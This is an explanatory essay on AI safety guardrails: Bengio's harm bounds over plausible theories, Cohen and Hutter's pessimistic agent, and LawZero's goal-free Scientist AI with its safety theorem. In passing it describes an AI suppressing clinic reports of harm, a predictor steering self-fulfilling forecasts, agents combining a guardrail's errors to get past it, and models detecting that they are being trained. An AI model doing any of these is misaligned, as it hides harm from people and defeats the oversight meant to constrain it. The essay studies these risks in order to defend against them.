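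Bengio had started with a simpler rule. In *AI Scientists*, a blog post from May 2023, he wanted to reject an action if the probability of major harm, averaged over the theories, exceeded a tiny threshold that people would choose. He still used the average that December in a talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, where he described a robot in front of two doors. Two theories fit everything the robot has seen. Under the first, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right. If the theories are equally likely and the robot picks one at random to act on, people die with probability 1/4, because they die only when the first theory is true and the robot picks the second. A robot that considers both theories goes right, since neither predicts deaths there.

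Averaging is enough to protect people here because the left door has a 50% chance of killing them. Near the end of the talk, Bengio raised a harder case, in which almost no theory except the true one predicts danger, so the average probability of harm is small. In the water example, the additive likewise stays under a 1% limit on that average despite the lead theory. Bengio suggested searching the probable theories for one that predicts the action would be catastrophic. Two months later, this search was central to his proposal.

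### The test multiplies two probabilities

The test of February 2024 rejects an action if, for some theory,

P(theory, harm | action, context, data) > threshold

The left-hand side is the probability that the theory is true and that harm follows. It equals the theory's probability given the data, multiplied by the chance of harm if the theory is true. A fairly improbable theory can therefore block an action if it makes harm very likely, but a theory with almost no support cannot.

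Call the other two theories about the additive the breakdown theory and the lingering theory. The products are:

- breakdown: 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009
- lingering: 0.09 × 0.002 = 0.00018
- lead: 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006

With a threshold of 1%, no theory blocks the additive. The three products add up to the average harm, so none of them can be larger than it. This makes the rule more lenient than averaging at the same threshold, although it is meant to be more cautious. The threshold on the product therefore has to be much smaller than the risk people are prepared to accept, and the later paper shows how much smaller.

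Nobody can check infinitely many theories one by one, so Bengio would train a neural network to suggest plausible theories on which the proposed action does harm. He compares this to the way a frightening but plausible thought makes a person hesitate. If a good search finds no such theory above the threshold, this gives some confidence that there is none, but, as with red-teaming, the search may have missed it. Bengio would prefer a proof that no such theory exists, and mentions davidad's branch-and-bound certificates as a way to get one.

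The check is at least narrower than ordinary evaluations of a whole AI, which Bengio calls spot checks in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. A guardrail only has to judge the proposed action in the situation that has come up.

### If the data come from a source that never changes

In Bengio and colleagues' paper, the committee of wise people becomes a countable list of theories. Each theory has a prior (its probability before any data) and a posterior (its probability after the data). Each theory also gives a probability for every possible observation and a probability of harm for every context. For an AI agent, an observation might consist of a state of the world, the action taken, the next state and the reward. The context is the current state and the agent's proposed action.

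The paper begins with the easier case, in which observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d., or "independent and identically distributed"). Testing samples from randomly chosen taps would be an example, as long as the water doesn't change. If the true theory has a positive prior and no two theories give the same distribution over observations, then with probability 1 the true theory's posterior tends to 1, so from some point on it is more probable than any rival.

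The proof uses a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob. Suppose somebody draws the true theory at random from the prior and then generates data from it. Doob showed that the posterior will settle on the true theory with probability 1. If this had a positive chance of failing for some theory with a positive prior, there would be a positive chance of drawing that theory and seeing the failure, which would contradict Doob's result. So the posterior will settle on the true theory with probability 1 whichever theory on the list is true, provided that theory has a positive prior.

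How quickly this happens depends on how much the theories disagree. Suppose the true theory gives each water sample a 50% chance of testing clean, while a rival gives it 80%. A clean sample multiplies the odds in favour of the true theory by 0.625, and a contaminated one multiplies them by 2.5. Since the two results are equally common, the typical factor per sample is √(0.625 × 2.5) = 1.25, and about 21 samples turn even odds into 100 to 1. A rival that disagrees with the true theory only in rare circumstances loses probability much more slowly.

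To get from here to a harm bound, Bengio and colleagues pick out a cautious theory, the one with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, its chance of harm is no higher than the cautious theory's. Write p for a posterior and h for a chance of harm, with T for the true theory and C for the cautious one. Then

p<sub>T</sub> h<sub>C</sub> ≥ p<sub>C</sub> h<sub>C</sub> ≥ p<sub>T</sub> h<sub>T</sub>

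The left-hand inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the right-hand one holds because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by p<sub>T</sub> gives h<sub>C</sub> ≥ h<sub>T</sub>, so the guardrail can compare h<sub>C</sub> with the limit. In the water example, the lead theory has the largest product, so the bound is 0.6 and the guardrail rejects the additive.

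This result only holds "from some point on", and nobody can tell from the data when that point has come. Suppose that more samples reduce the probability of the lead theory to 0.001 and leave the breakdown theory at 0.91 and the lingering theory at 0.089. The breakdown theory now has the largest product (0.00091, against 0.0006 for the lead theory), so the bound drops to 0.001. That is half the real risk if the lingering theory is true, and 1/600 of it if the lead theory is true. The result also excludes the two alarms that always ring together, because both theories about them predict the same records.

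### If the AI's own actions affect the data

An AI that acts changes what it will observe next, so its data are not independent draws from a fixed source. Under these conditions the true theory may never win. Bengio and colleagues prove instead that it is unlikely ever to lose very much. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment, however long the AI runs:

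posterior of the true theory ≥ δ × prior of the true theory

If the true theory starts at 0.1, for instance, there is at most a 5% chance that it ever falls below 0.005.

The proof looks at 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, a number that goes up when the data are misleading. On average, this number does not rise from one observation to the next. Let p<sub>j</sub> be the current probability of theory j, and q<sub>j</sub>(z) the probability that theory j gives to the next observation being z. Bayes' rule says that after observing z, the number is

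Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub> q<sub>j</sub>(z) / (p<sub>T</sub> q<sub>T</sub>(z))

Since the observation comes from the true theory, we average this over z with weights q<sub>T</sub>(z), which cancel the q<sub>T</sub>(z) in the denominator. The remaining sum over all the theories' predictions is at most 1, so the average is at most 1/p<sub>T</sub>, the number we started with.

In the water example, if the true theory (50% of samples are clean) and its rival (80% are clean) each start with a probability of 0.5, the number starts at 2. A clean sample lowers the true theory's probability to about 0.385, which raises the number to 2.6. A contaminated sample raises the probability to about 0.714, which lowers the number to 1.4. Each result happens half the time, so the number's average after one sample is still 2.

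A quantity that never rises on average is called a supermartingale, and if it is never negative, it is unlikely ever to rise far above its starting value. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow, and plays only fair games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20. Otherwise, he could expect to make a profit by playing until he reached £20 and then stopping. Similarly, 1 divided by the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, which would mean the posterior had fallen to a twentieth of the prior. The general rule is called Ville's inequality.

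Bengio and colleagues use an example with two theories to show that no better general bound of this kind is possible. The true theory has a prior of 0.1 and its rival has a prior of 0.9. The true theory gives a particular first observation a probability of 5%, and the rival gives it 100%. After that, both predict a series of fair coin tosses. There is therefore a 5% chance that the true theory's posterior probability falls to about 0.0055 at the first step, and it stays there because no later observation distinguishes the two theories.

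### From the true theory's weight to a limit on harm

The paper's weak bound is one of two ways to turn this into a harm bound. It takes the largest product of a theory's posterior and the chance of harm under that theory, as Bengio's original test does, and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, so dividing its own product by that quantity gives at least the true chance of harm. The largest product is at least as large as the true theory's, so the bound is also never below the true chance of harm.

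The division makes the bound very loose. Suppose that the true theory about the additive, whichever it is, had a prior of 0.1, and take δ = 0.05. Then every product has to be divided by 0.005, which is the same as multiplying it by 200. The largest product is 0.006, so the bound on the chance of harm is 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability is higher than 1. Even if more data made the breakdown theory certain, the bound would be 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, and the additive would still fail a 1% limit. To enforce a 1% limit on harm, Bengio's original test would need a threshold of 0.00005 on the product.

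The better bound is the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory, without multiplying that probability by anything. To find the plausible theories, we rank all the theories from highest to lowest posterior. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The designers choose α, which must be smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory.

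With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is then always admissible, because its posterior never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α, and the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1. Since the true theory is in the set, the highest chance of harm given by any theory in the set is at least the true chance. This is Bengio's February 2024 argument, now with a proof that the true theory is plausible with probability at least 1 − δ.

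A plain cut-off at α would support the same proof, but it could leave the set empty. If a thousand theories each had a posterior of 0.001, none would reach a cut-off of 0.005. Under the paper's definition, the top-ranked theory always qualifies, and in this example the top 200 would.

For the additive, α has to be just under 0.005. The lead theory is last in the ranking, so it is in the set if its posterior is at least α × 1. Its posterior is 0.01, so it is included and the bound is 0.6. When more samples reduce that posterior to 0.001, the lead theory drops out. The lingering theory then has the highest chance of harm in the set, and the bound falls to 0.002.

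| | Before the extra samples | After the extra samples |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown, lingering and lead theories | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.91, 0.089, 0.001 |
| Average harm | 0.007 | 0.0017 |
| Bound for i.i.d. data, valid only "from some point on" | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Weak bound | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Bound over admissible theories | 0.6 | 0.002 |

Under a 1% limit, the rule based on admissible theories blocks the additive at first and lets it through later. Letting it through could be a mistake, because the lead theory might be true. If it is, its posterior has fallen to a hundredth of its prior, and the chance of this ever happening to a true theory is at most 1%.

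The 5% in this guarantee is the chance that the true theory is ever missing from the set during the AI's lifetime. The limit on harm applies to each action separately, so many approved actions can still add up to a large risk. A 5% chance that the guarantee fails is also high if the harm in question is a catastrophe. Designers can choose a smaller δ, but this makes the AI more cautious. With δ = 0.001, α has to be just under 0.0001. The lead theory then stays in the set even after the extra samples, and the bound goes back up to 0.6.

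Designers also do not know which theory is true, so they cannot look up its prior and need a figure that they are confident is below it. A prior of 0.1 is high for one theory among all those that a computer program can express, and a realistic α may have to be so small that the rule blocks almost every action.

Bengio sees it as an advantage that this approach needs a great deal of computing power but not unlimited data. More computing power should make the estimated posteriors more accurate, so a more powerful AI would also be safer. The bound over admissible theories holds from the first observation. But when there is little data, hardly any theories have been eliminated, and an action has to look safe under nearly all of them. The rule becomes usable as more data eliminate more theories.

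### Harm that happens and harm that somebody records

The rule also helps when the data cannot distinguish between two ideas of harm. Suppose the city learns about lead poisoning only from clinic reports. One theory defines harm as people being poisoned, and another defines it as a clinic reporting a poisoning. As long as the clinics report accurately, both theories predict the same data, so the data don't change their relative probabilities from the priors. If the reports become unreliable, the data will favour the second theory because they consist of reports, even though people want the AI to use the first.

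An AI that had settled on the wrong theory would see no harm in suppressing the reports. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α very probably keeps both theories in the set for as long as the recording works. If tampering with the records counts as harmful under the right theory, the guardrail can block the AI's first attempt. If an attempt succeeds, this protection may fail, because false records can then push the right theory out of the set. The rule also cannot define harm. Bengio and colleagues do not require developers to write down a definition, but they need some process that produces information about harm, and they leave building it to future work.

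### The exploding bandit

The paper tests the rules in a small simulated "bandit", a game in which an agent chooses among ten slot machine arms. Each arm has a random list of ten zeros and ones, which the agent can see. A single hidden list, also random and ten digits long, determines what the arms pay. An arm's average payout is the number of places where both its own list and the hidden list have a one, and actual payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory. The agent starts by giving the theories equal probability and updates after every payout. It chooses arms at random but favours those it expects to pay well.

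If a payout exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set this level at the average payout expected from the best arm, so pulling an arm with that average causes an explosion about half the time. They wanted to imitate situations in which what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An arm's average payout has to be about 1.3 below the level to keep the chance of an explosion under 10%, and about 2.3 below for 1%. An episode also ends after 25 turns or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

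The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, each with several limits on the chance of an explosion.

| The guardrail rejects an arm if the limit is exceeded by | Result |
|---|---|
| the chance of an explosion on the true theory (which a real guardrail could not know) | Almost no deaths with strict limits, many with a limit of 10% |
| the average chance over all theories | No deaths with strict limits, frequent deaths with looser ones, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
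| the chance on the theory with the largest product | About as cautious as the admissible-set rule with a low α |
| the highest chance among admissible theories | Few deaths and little reward when α is near 0, frequent deaths when α is near 1 |

When the limit was 10%, many agents died even with the guardrail that had access to the truth. The deaths came from accumulated risk rather than faulty estimates, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

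At intermediate values of α, the admissible-set rule performed much like plain averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the rule to averaging, but one should not expect an advantage in this setting. The researchers drew the hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent started with, so the agent's probabilities were correct. The case for looking at the worst plausible theory is strongest when those probabilities might be wrong.

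In a separate run, the researchers let an agent choose arms at random, without guardrails or explosions, and recorded how often the highest chance of an explosion in the admissible set was at least the true one. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees, but only because the guarantee there is weak or absent. Every hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. The high overall rate is also misleading, because the overestimates came from the less dangerous arms. A guardrail is most needed for the dangerous ones, but when the true chance of an explosion was 50%, a large α usually led to an estimate that was too low.

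In this game the true theory is always on the list, the computer can calculate every posterior exactly, and harm is a number that the agent sees immediately. The agent does not try to get around the guardrail. The experiment shows that the formulas behave as predicted and that α strongly affects the balance between deaths and reward. It does not test whether neural networks could estimate the probabilities for a realistic set of theories, or whether an AI that proposes actions would learn to exploit errors in those estimates. Bengio and colleagues list both as open problems.

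### The pessimistic agent from which the rule comes

Michael Cohen had worked on a similar idea before he joined Bengio. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from rewards. The agent adds world models to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over that set. This is the economists' maxmin rule, applied to a set of models that changes as the agent learns.

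A larger β makes the agent more pessimistic. With β = 0.95, an agent in the water example would ignore the lead theory, because the breakdown and lingering theories together already have a probability of 0.99. It would consider the lead theory only if β were at least 0.99.

An agent like this has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent picks one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. If that exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of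 deferring tends to zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that a computer can recognise within certain limits of time and memory, if β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never cause the event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers do not need to describe the event or even to have thought of it.

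To prove this, Cohen and Hutter imagine a twin of the true world model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward for ever. Because the predictions are the same until the event, the ratio between the two models' probabilities stays constant until then. The true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall very far, by the same argument about fair bets that Bengio and colleagues use, so the twin's probability is unlikely to fall very far either. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers. Any action that would cause the event therefore has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

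The chance that the agent breaks a precedent is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior. If the true model has a prior of 0.1 and its twin a prior of 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.99995. The more complicated the event, the smaller the twin's prior is likely to be, and the more pessimistic the agent has to be. Cohen and Hutter suggest that letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long period before the agent takes over could raise the true model's probability. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a new kind of disaster will tend to avoid equally simple new kinds of success unless the mentor produces them first.

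Cohen and Hutter hope that such an agent could still do better than a human mentor. In a toy example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. For realistic cases they have only an informal argument, that people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real. They also admit that the agent could run only with a very simple class of models. Their proofs, like those of Bengio and colleagues, require the true model to be in the class.

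The admissible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), in which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda describe a learner that copies a demonstrator and sometimes asks the demonstrator to act instead. The parameter α has a similar role there: a lower value makes the learner resemble the demonstrator more closely. Bengio and colleagues adapted one of the paper's theorems to show that the true theory stays admissible.

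Bengio's guardrail accepts or rejects actions that another system proposes, whereas the pessimistic agent plans its own. Developers could therefore, in principle, add the guardrail to an AI that they trained in some other way. When every option looks dangerous, the pessimistic agent asks a mentor for help, but the guardrail has no mentor, so in the bandit game the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues suggest bringing back a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, to limit how much the guardrail's caution holds the AI back.

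## Does a predictor without goals make the guarantee easier to obtain?

Bengio's guardrail would rely on a neural network to estimate the probabilities in its harm bounds. If the network's mistakes were random, the guardrail would still block many dangerous actions. But a network with a goal of its own would underestimate the harm of the dangerous actions that served that goal, so the guardrail would fail to block them.

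Bengio thinks that today's training methods could produce such a network. Developers first train a model to imitate text written by people, who have goals, and then reward it for answers that users like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the possible result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in the system's answers.

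Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, in June 2025 to build an alternative. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that philanthropic backers gave it $40 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that it grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded, and chose to be a non-profit so that market and government pressure would not compromise safety. The $300 million in that headline is a maximum, since LawZero (2026) announced "up to" 300 million Canadian dollars.

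### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Scientist AI as having two parts. One is a model that generates theories to explain the data. The other is an inference machine that uses those theories to assign probabilities to answers to questions.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances (the things a system can do, such as sending email), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (which covers learning, memory and reasoning). LawZero wants to build a system with high intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. For example, if two theories explain the past equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them and does not look for an experiment to decide between them.

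In the 2026 version, a Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer suggests other statements that might bear on it. If the question is whether the water additive will poison anyone, the Explainer might suggest "the additive dissolves lead". The Predictor estimates the probability of that statement, then the chance of poisoning if it is true and if it is false. The system averages those two chances, weighted by the probability that the statement is true or false.

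Only the Predictor has to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer may sometimes produce a misleading argument, because the Predictor checks every step, much as a proof checker can verify a proof from an untrusted source. Omissions are harder to catch. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfect, the choice of statements would not affect the answer, but an imperfect Predictor could miss the lead if the Explainer left it out.

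### Separating facts from claims

LawZero also wants to change the training data, in a step it calls contextualization. It would enter direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody said it, with the source and date. If the manufacturer's leaflet describes the additive as harmless, the data would contain only the fact that the leaflet describes it that way.

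The Predictor then has to explain why the leaflet exists. The Explainer must always include "the additive is harmless" among the possible explanations, along with any others, such as a commercial motive. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to favour facts about the world over imitation, because a single fact can explain many records, such as laboratory results, clinic reports and the leaflet. Users can later ask about the additive in the form reserved for facts, and the answer should be the Predictor's own estimate, not what a manufacturer would say.

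In most fields, though, nearly all the data consist of claims. The argument assumes that the factual form keeps its ordinary meaning even where the Predictor has seen hardly any established facts. Bengio named this assumption when asked, in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, which part of the plan might be hardest. He has arguments that the meanings should not drift but could not completely rule out that they would, and he suggested testing whether the Predictor understands statements as an ordinary language model does. Contextualization is so far a list of requirements, without an algorithm that meets them.

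The "ELK" in the title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has learned. Bengio does not claim to solve this problem, but he argues that a guardrail can work without a full solution, because it can block an action whenever the Predictor's answer is uncertain. The Predictor can leave out some of what it has learned as long as its confident answers are true, and he expects those answers to become reliable with enough data and computing power. It is still unknown how much of each a given level of reliability requires.

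### No reward for what a prediction brings about

An accurate predictor could still have an incentive to interfere with the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and must also predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

LawZero's answer is consequence invariance, the requirement that the training signal not depend on the effects of using a prediction. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and may not choose between versions by how well each one's forecasts turned out after release. They may add later observations to the data for a new training run. Nothing in the current run would reward a predictor for influencing its successors through those observations, though critics worry that it could do so.

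The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, and some forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose that a bank's customers stay calm if the published chance of a bank run is 5%, but rush to withdraw their money if it is 90%. Either forecast would then be about right. In training, the Predictor only answers hypothetical questions of the form "if you published 90%, how likely would a run be?" The scaffold, not the Predictor, chooses which figure to publish. It is ordinary program code around the Predictor and follows written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

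The 2026 paper also defines consequence invariance formally. If possible futures are swapped in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the swapped futures as it treated the originals. In the paper's example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Left and right are mirror images, so a predictor that steered the marker towards +5 would also have to steer it towards −5. It therefore cannot reliably bring the marker to +5 from both sides. But it can steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. This means the definition protects only against outcomes that have an equally probable counterpart, and Bengio and colleagues do not work out how many real harms have one.

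They require this symmetry of the training process rather than of every predictor it produces, because an imperfect predictor will almost always make some lopsided errors. They also admit that the symmetry is hard to test from the outside.

### What the 2026 theorem proves

The designers first choose an event that counts as harm. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of that harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure will work, but also a 30% chance that telling the user this will lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the prediction.

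The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, going from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as going from 1% to 2%. The probabilities are averages over all the theories, so the lead theory would get only 1% of the weight. The 2026 argument does not use Bengio's earlier rule, under which a single plausible theory can block an action. Developers could in principle combine the two by asking the Predictor for the chance of harm under each theory separately.

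A Predictor counts as dangerous if, compared with never answering anything, using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a threshold the designers set. The theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a Predictor.

To prove it, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, a number that measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the correct posterior. They then define two quantities. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. At every stage of training,

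probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

The bound holds because, whichever band the Predictor is in, the dangerous share there began at R<sub>shell</sub> or less, and training multiplied it by at most C<sub>bad</sub>. The product of the two numbers therefore also limits the average over bands. If R<sub>shell</sub> is one in a billion and C<sub>bad</sub> is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C<sub>bad</sub> is 10 billion, the bound is 10, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1. The bound is useful only if the two numbers are small enough, and nobody can calculate either of them directly.

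### Why a dangerous predictor would need many errors

Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that a single wrong answer is unlikely to cause. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose this takes 100 dangerous replies to each user, and the guardrail has to approve them all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make each error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Bengio made a similar estimate for the board game Go in his talk. If about one move in a hundred is good and winning takes a hundred good moves, a random player wins with probability 10<sup>−200</sup>.

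Trained programs nevertheless often win at Go, because their training rewards winning. The argument for safety is that the Predictor's training never rewards harm, so it does not select for the rare Predictors that cause it. Dangerous Predictors must also make errors about harm, which increase their training loss.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption. Their theorem does not rely on it, and an appendix replaces it with a geometric argument. Suppose a Predictor's deviations from the posterior point in a random direction in a space with a million dimensions, roughly one for each possible question. If 10,000 of these dimensions matter for the harm, they account on average for 1% of the total squared deviation. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for 2% or more is at most about e<sup>−1,957</sup>, or 10<sup>−850</sup>.

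Several corrections then weaken the bound. They allow for the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm, any bias in the random networks, and any accidental clue in the training process about where the dangerous Predictors are. Bengio and colleagues expect the corrections for patterns and clues to grow with the number of coordinated errors, not with the much larger number of possible questions. Even so, in this example, corrections of just 0.2 per error could total 2,000 and cancel the exponent. The argument is much stronger if the harm requires a large share of the total deviation. If it requires half, the exponent is about 807,000.

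A neural network's errors often have a common cause, so they also probably don't point in random directions. A guardrail that has never learned to recognise one kind of manipulation may misjudge it in every conversation, so that one gap could produce all 10,000 errors without any hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors hardly affect the training loss.

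Measuring R<sub>shell</sub> would mean drawing random networks until one predicted well, checking whether it was dangerous, and repeating this many times. This is infeasible for a large network, because almost no random network predicts well. One critic of the 2025 proposal had already cited this way of finding a network as one that people would not consider safer than ordinary training.

### What the argument assumes

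Formally, the theorem needs little more than a finite C<sub>bad</sub>. It takes many more assumptions to show that the bound is small and that a Predictor which passes is accurate and safe to use.

| Assumption | Why it matters | Support in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| The true causal model is among those that the prior allows | Without it, more data need not lead to the right probabilities | Language and computer code can express every known scientific model |
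| The data are informative and contextualized, and nobody chose them to steer the result | The Predictor should learn about the world, not imitate people | Requirements only |
| Statements in factual form keep their ordinary meaning | Questions about harm have to be about harm | Informal arguments and proposed tests |
| The same causal laws hold in the past and the future | Past data can then support forecasts | A requirement |
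| Only the correct posterior has zero training loss, and questions about harm count towards the loss | Training should correct errors about harm | A requirement for the design |
| No part of training depends on the consequences of predictions | Training then has no direct reason to favour dangerous Predictors | A requirement that is hard to test |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band | This keeps R<sub>shell</sub> small | The geometric argument, not yet worked out for any specific harm |
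| Training does not make them much more common within a band | This keeps C<sub>bad</sub> small | An inference from the lack of any reward for harm |
| A perfect Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough overall | Otherwise the target of training is itself dangerous | An assumption to check for each use |
| Withholding an answer is the safe choice | The guardrail measures harm relative to withholding | An assumption about where people use the system |

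The assumption about a perfect Predictor does not follow from the guardrail's rule, because small risks from many answers can add up. The assumption also allows a simpler safety argument, which does not require dangerous Predictors to be rare. Given enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the correct posterior, and the guardrail then works as well as it would with a perfect Predictor. The theorem is meant to cover the period before training gets that far.

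### A guarantee about training, not about actions

The probability in the theorem is the chance that a training run produces a dangerous Predictor, whereas Bengio's earlier bounds limit the chance that a particular action causes harm. The theorem also defines danger by the correct posterior, not by what really happens. If the data contain no hint that the bacterium feeds on the additive, even the correct posterior may give that theory almost no weight. A Predictor that agreed with the posterior could then approve the additive without counting as dangerous, even if people died as a result.

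A predictor without goals therefore makes one part of the guarantee easier to obtain, because it would remove a reason to suspect that the estimates of harm are too low in the cases that matter most. The harm bounds would still hold only if the true theory were among the candidates and the estimates were close enough to the correct ones.

### When a classifier becomes a player

Fornasiere and colleagues write that a chess engine has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, but that a classifier has none if its training only rewards accurate probabilities. The 2025 proposal drew the same contrast, and its critics think the contrast is too sharp. Somebody could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality, then always play the move with the highest grade. The classifier would then be a chess player, although nothing inside it had changed. Similarly, somebody could ask a predictor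 which program would make a robot succeed at a task, and then run that program.

The best reply is that an accurate predictor's answers do not depend on how people will use them, except in self-fulfilling forecasts. If the person starts playing the moves with the lowest grades, the classifier gives the same grades as before and its side loses, whereas an agent that wanted to win would reverse its grades. Dangerous agents are worrying because they adapt to whatever people do with their answers and still steer towards the same outcome. The method of training makes a difference of degree. An AI that learns over many years from its effect on a company's share price will almost certainly become a powerful agent, and an AI that learns from a fixed set of data is much less likely to.

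This is a convincing answer to the claim that a predictor is as dangerous as any agent once people act on its output. It does not make the chess player harmless, because a grade for quality already shows which moves tend to win. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even if the Predictor inside it is not, and want any agency to be in the scaffold, where people can inspect it. For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues would also block questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD.

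Critics also point out that a predictor may need more computing power than an agent to reach the same level of ability, and that the extra computing power could make hidden goals more likely. Only experiments could show whether this risk outweighs the benefit of the safer training method.

### What the argument leaves out, and the evidence so far

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the safety paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It says the argument alone does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor. The release calls the chance of a dangerous system "extremely small" under the stated conditions, but the paper gives no figure.

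Excluding agentic systems matters because LawZero wants to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. The theorem relies on the Predictor's errors fitting together only by accident. An agent trying to get past the guardrail could search for unrelated errors and combine them into a plan, without any coordination by the Predictor. The paper leaves these adversarial questions to future work. Bengio said in his talk that people would also have to design the agents not to attack the guardrail, and that he had plans for this.

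No published experiment appears to test the Scientist AI. The one experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page, by Fornasiere, Bengio and others, is about ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activations while it processed one sentence, either by switching some of them off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off activations in this way during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training. This matters for any argument that assumes a model behaves the same way in training and in use, but it is little evidence of whether LawZero's method would produce a predictor without goals.

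To test directly whether dangerous Predictors are rare, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from different random starting points and looking for dangerous ones among those with similar training loss. They also suggest testing whether anything visible to the training process, such as the size of its updates, helps to identify the dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous Predictors with similar loss would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

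## Can the set of modelled worlds be made to include the real one?

The guarantees that davidad and Bengio hope for assume that the true theory is among those the model considers, which statisticians call realizability. When this assumption is false, the model is misspecified, but that is not always disastrous. A bridge designer who treats steel as a continuous material without atoms has the wrong theory of steel, but the bridge still stands. So critics of safety proofs must do more than point out that every model is wrong.

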